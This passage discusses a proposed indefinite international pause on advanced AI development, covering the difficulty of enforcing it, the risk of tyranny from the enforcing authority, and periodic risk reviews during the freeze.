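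thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if it included all relevant parties. Such a pause would remove Amodei's objection that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, but thezvi presumes that he would still be against it.

An indefinite freeze becomes harder to enforce each year. Scher and colleagues warn that, without limits on research, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. Leaders might then have to weigh the risk that a secret project would build superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves. The overhang also grows each year, which makes an abrupt end more dangerous and gives a cautious government another reason to extend the freeze.

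Belrose fears that the global authority needed to enforce a lasting pause would raise the risk of permanent tyranny, which she considers an existential catastrophe. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse powers such as tracking researchers and monitoring training, but they think the present course is worse because it might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. A body that counts permanent tyranny as a catastrophe would have to include the risk from its own inspectors as well as from the models they inspect.

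The body could at least require a public review every two years, with a new estimate of the risk added during the freeze. It would still have to decide what happens if it finds no grounds for ending the freeze. If the freeze expired automatically, companies could wait for the date. If it continued automatically, risk would keep adding up without anyone having chosen to accept it. A body that took its limit seriously would tighten the rules by lowering the ceiling and withdrawing the most dangerous models. If this cut the yearly risk from 0.2% to 0.05%, adding another 1% would take twenty years instead of five, but people would lose some of the models that the freeze had left available.
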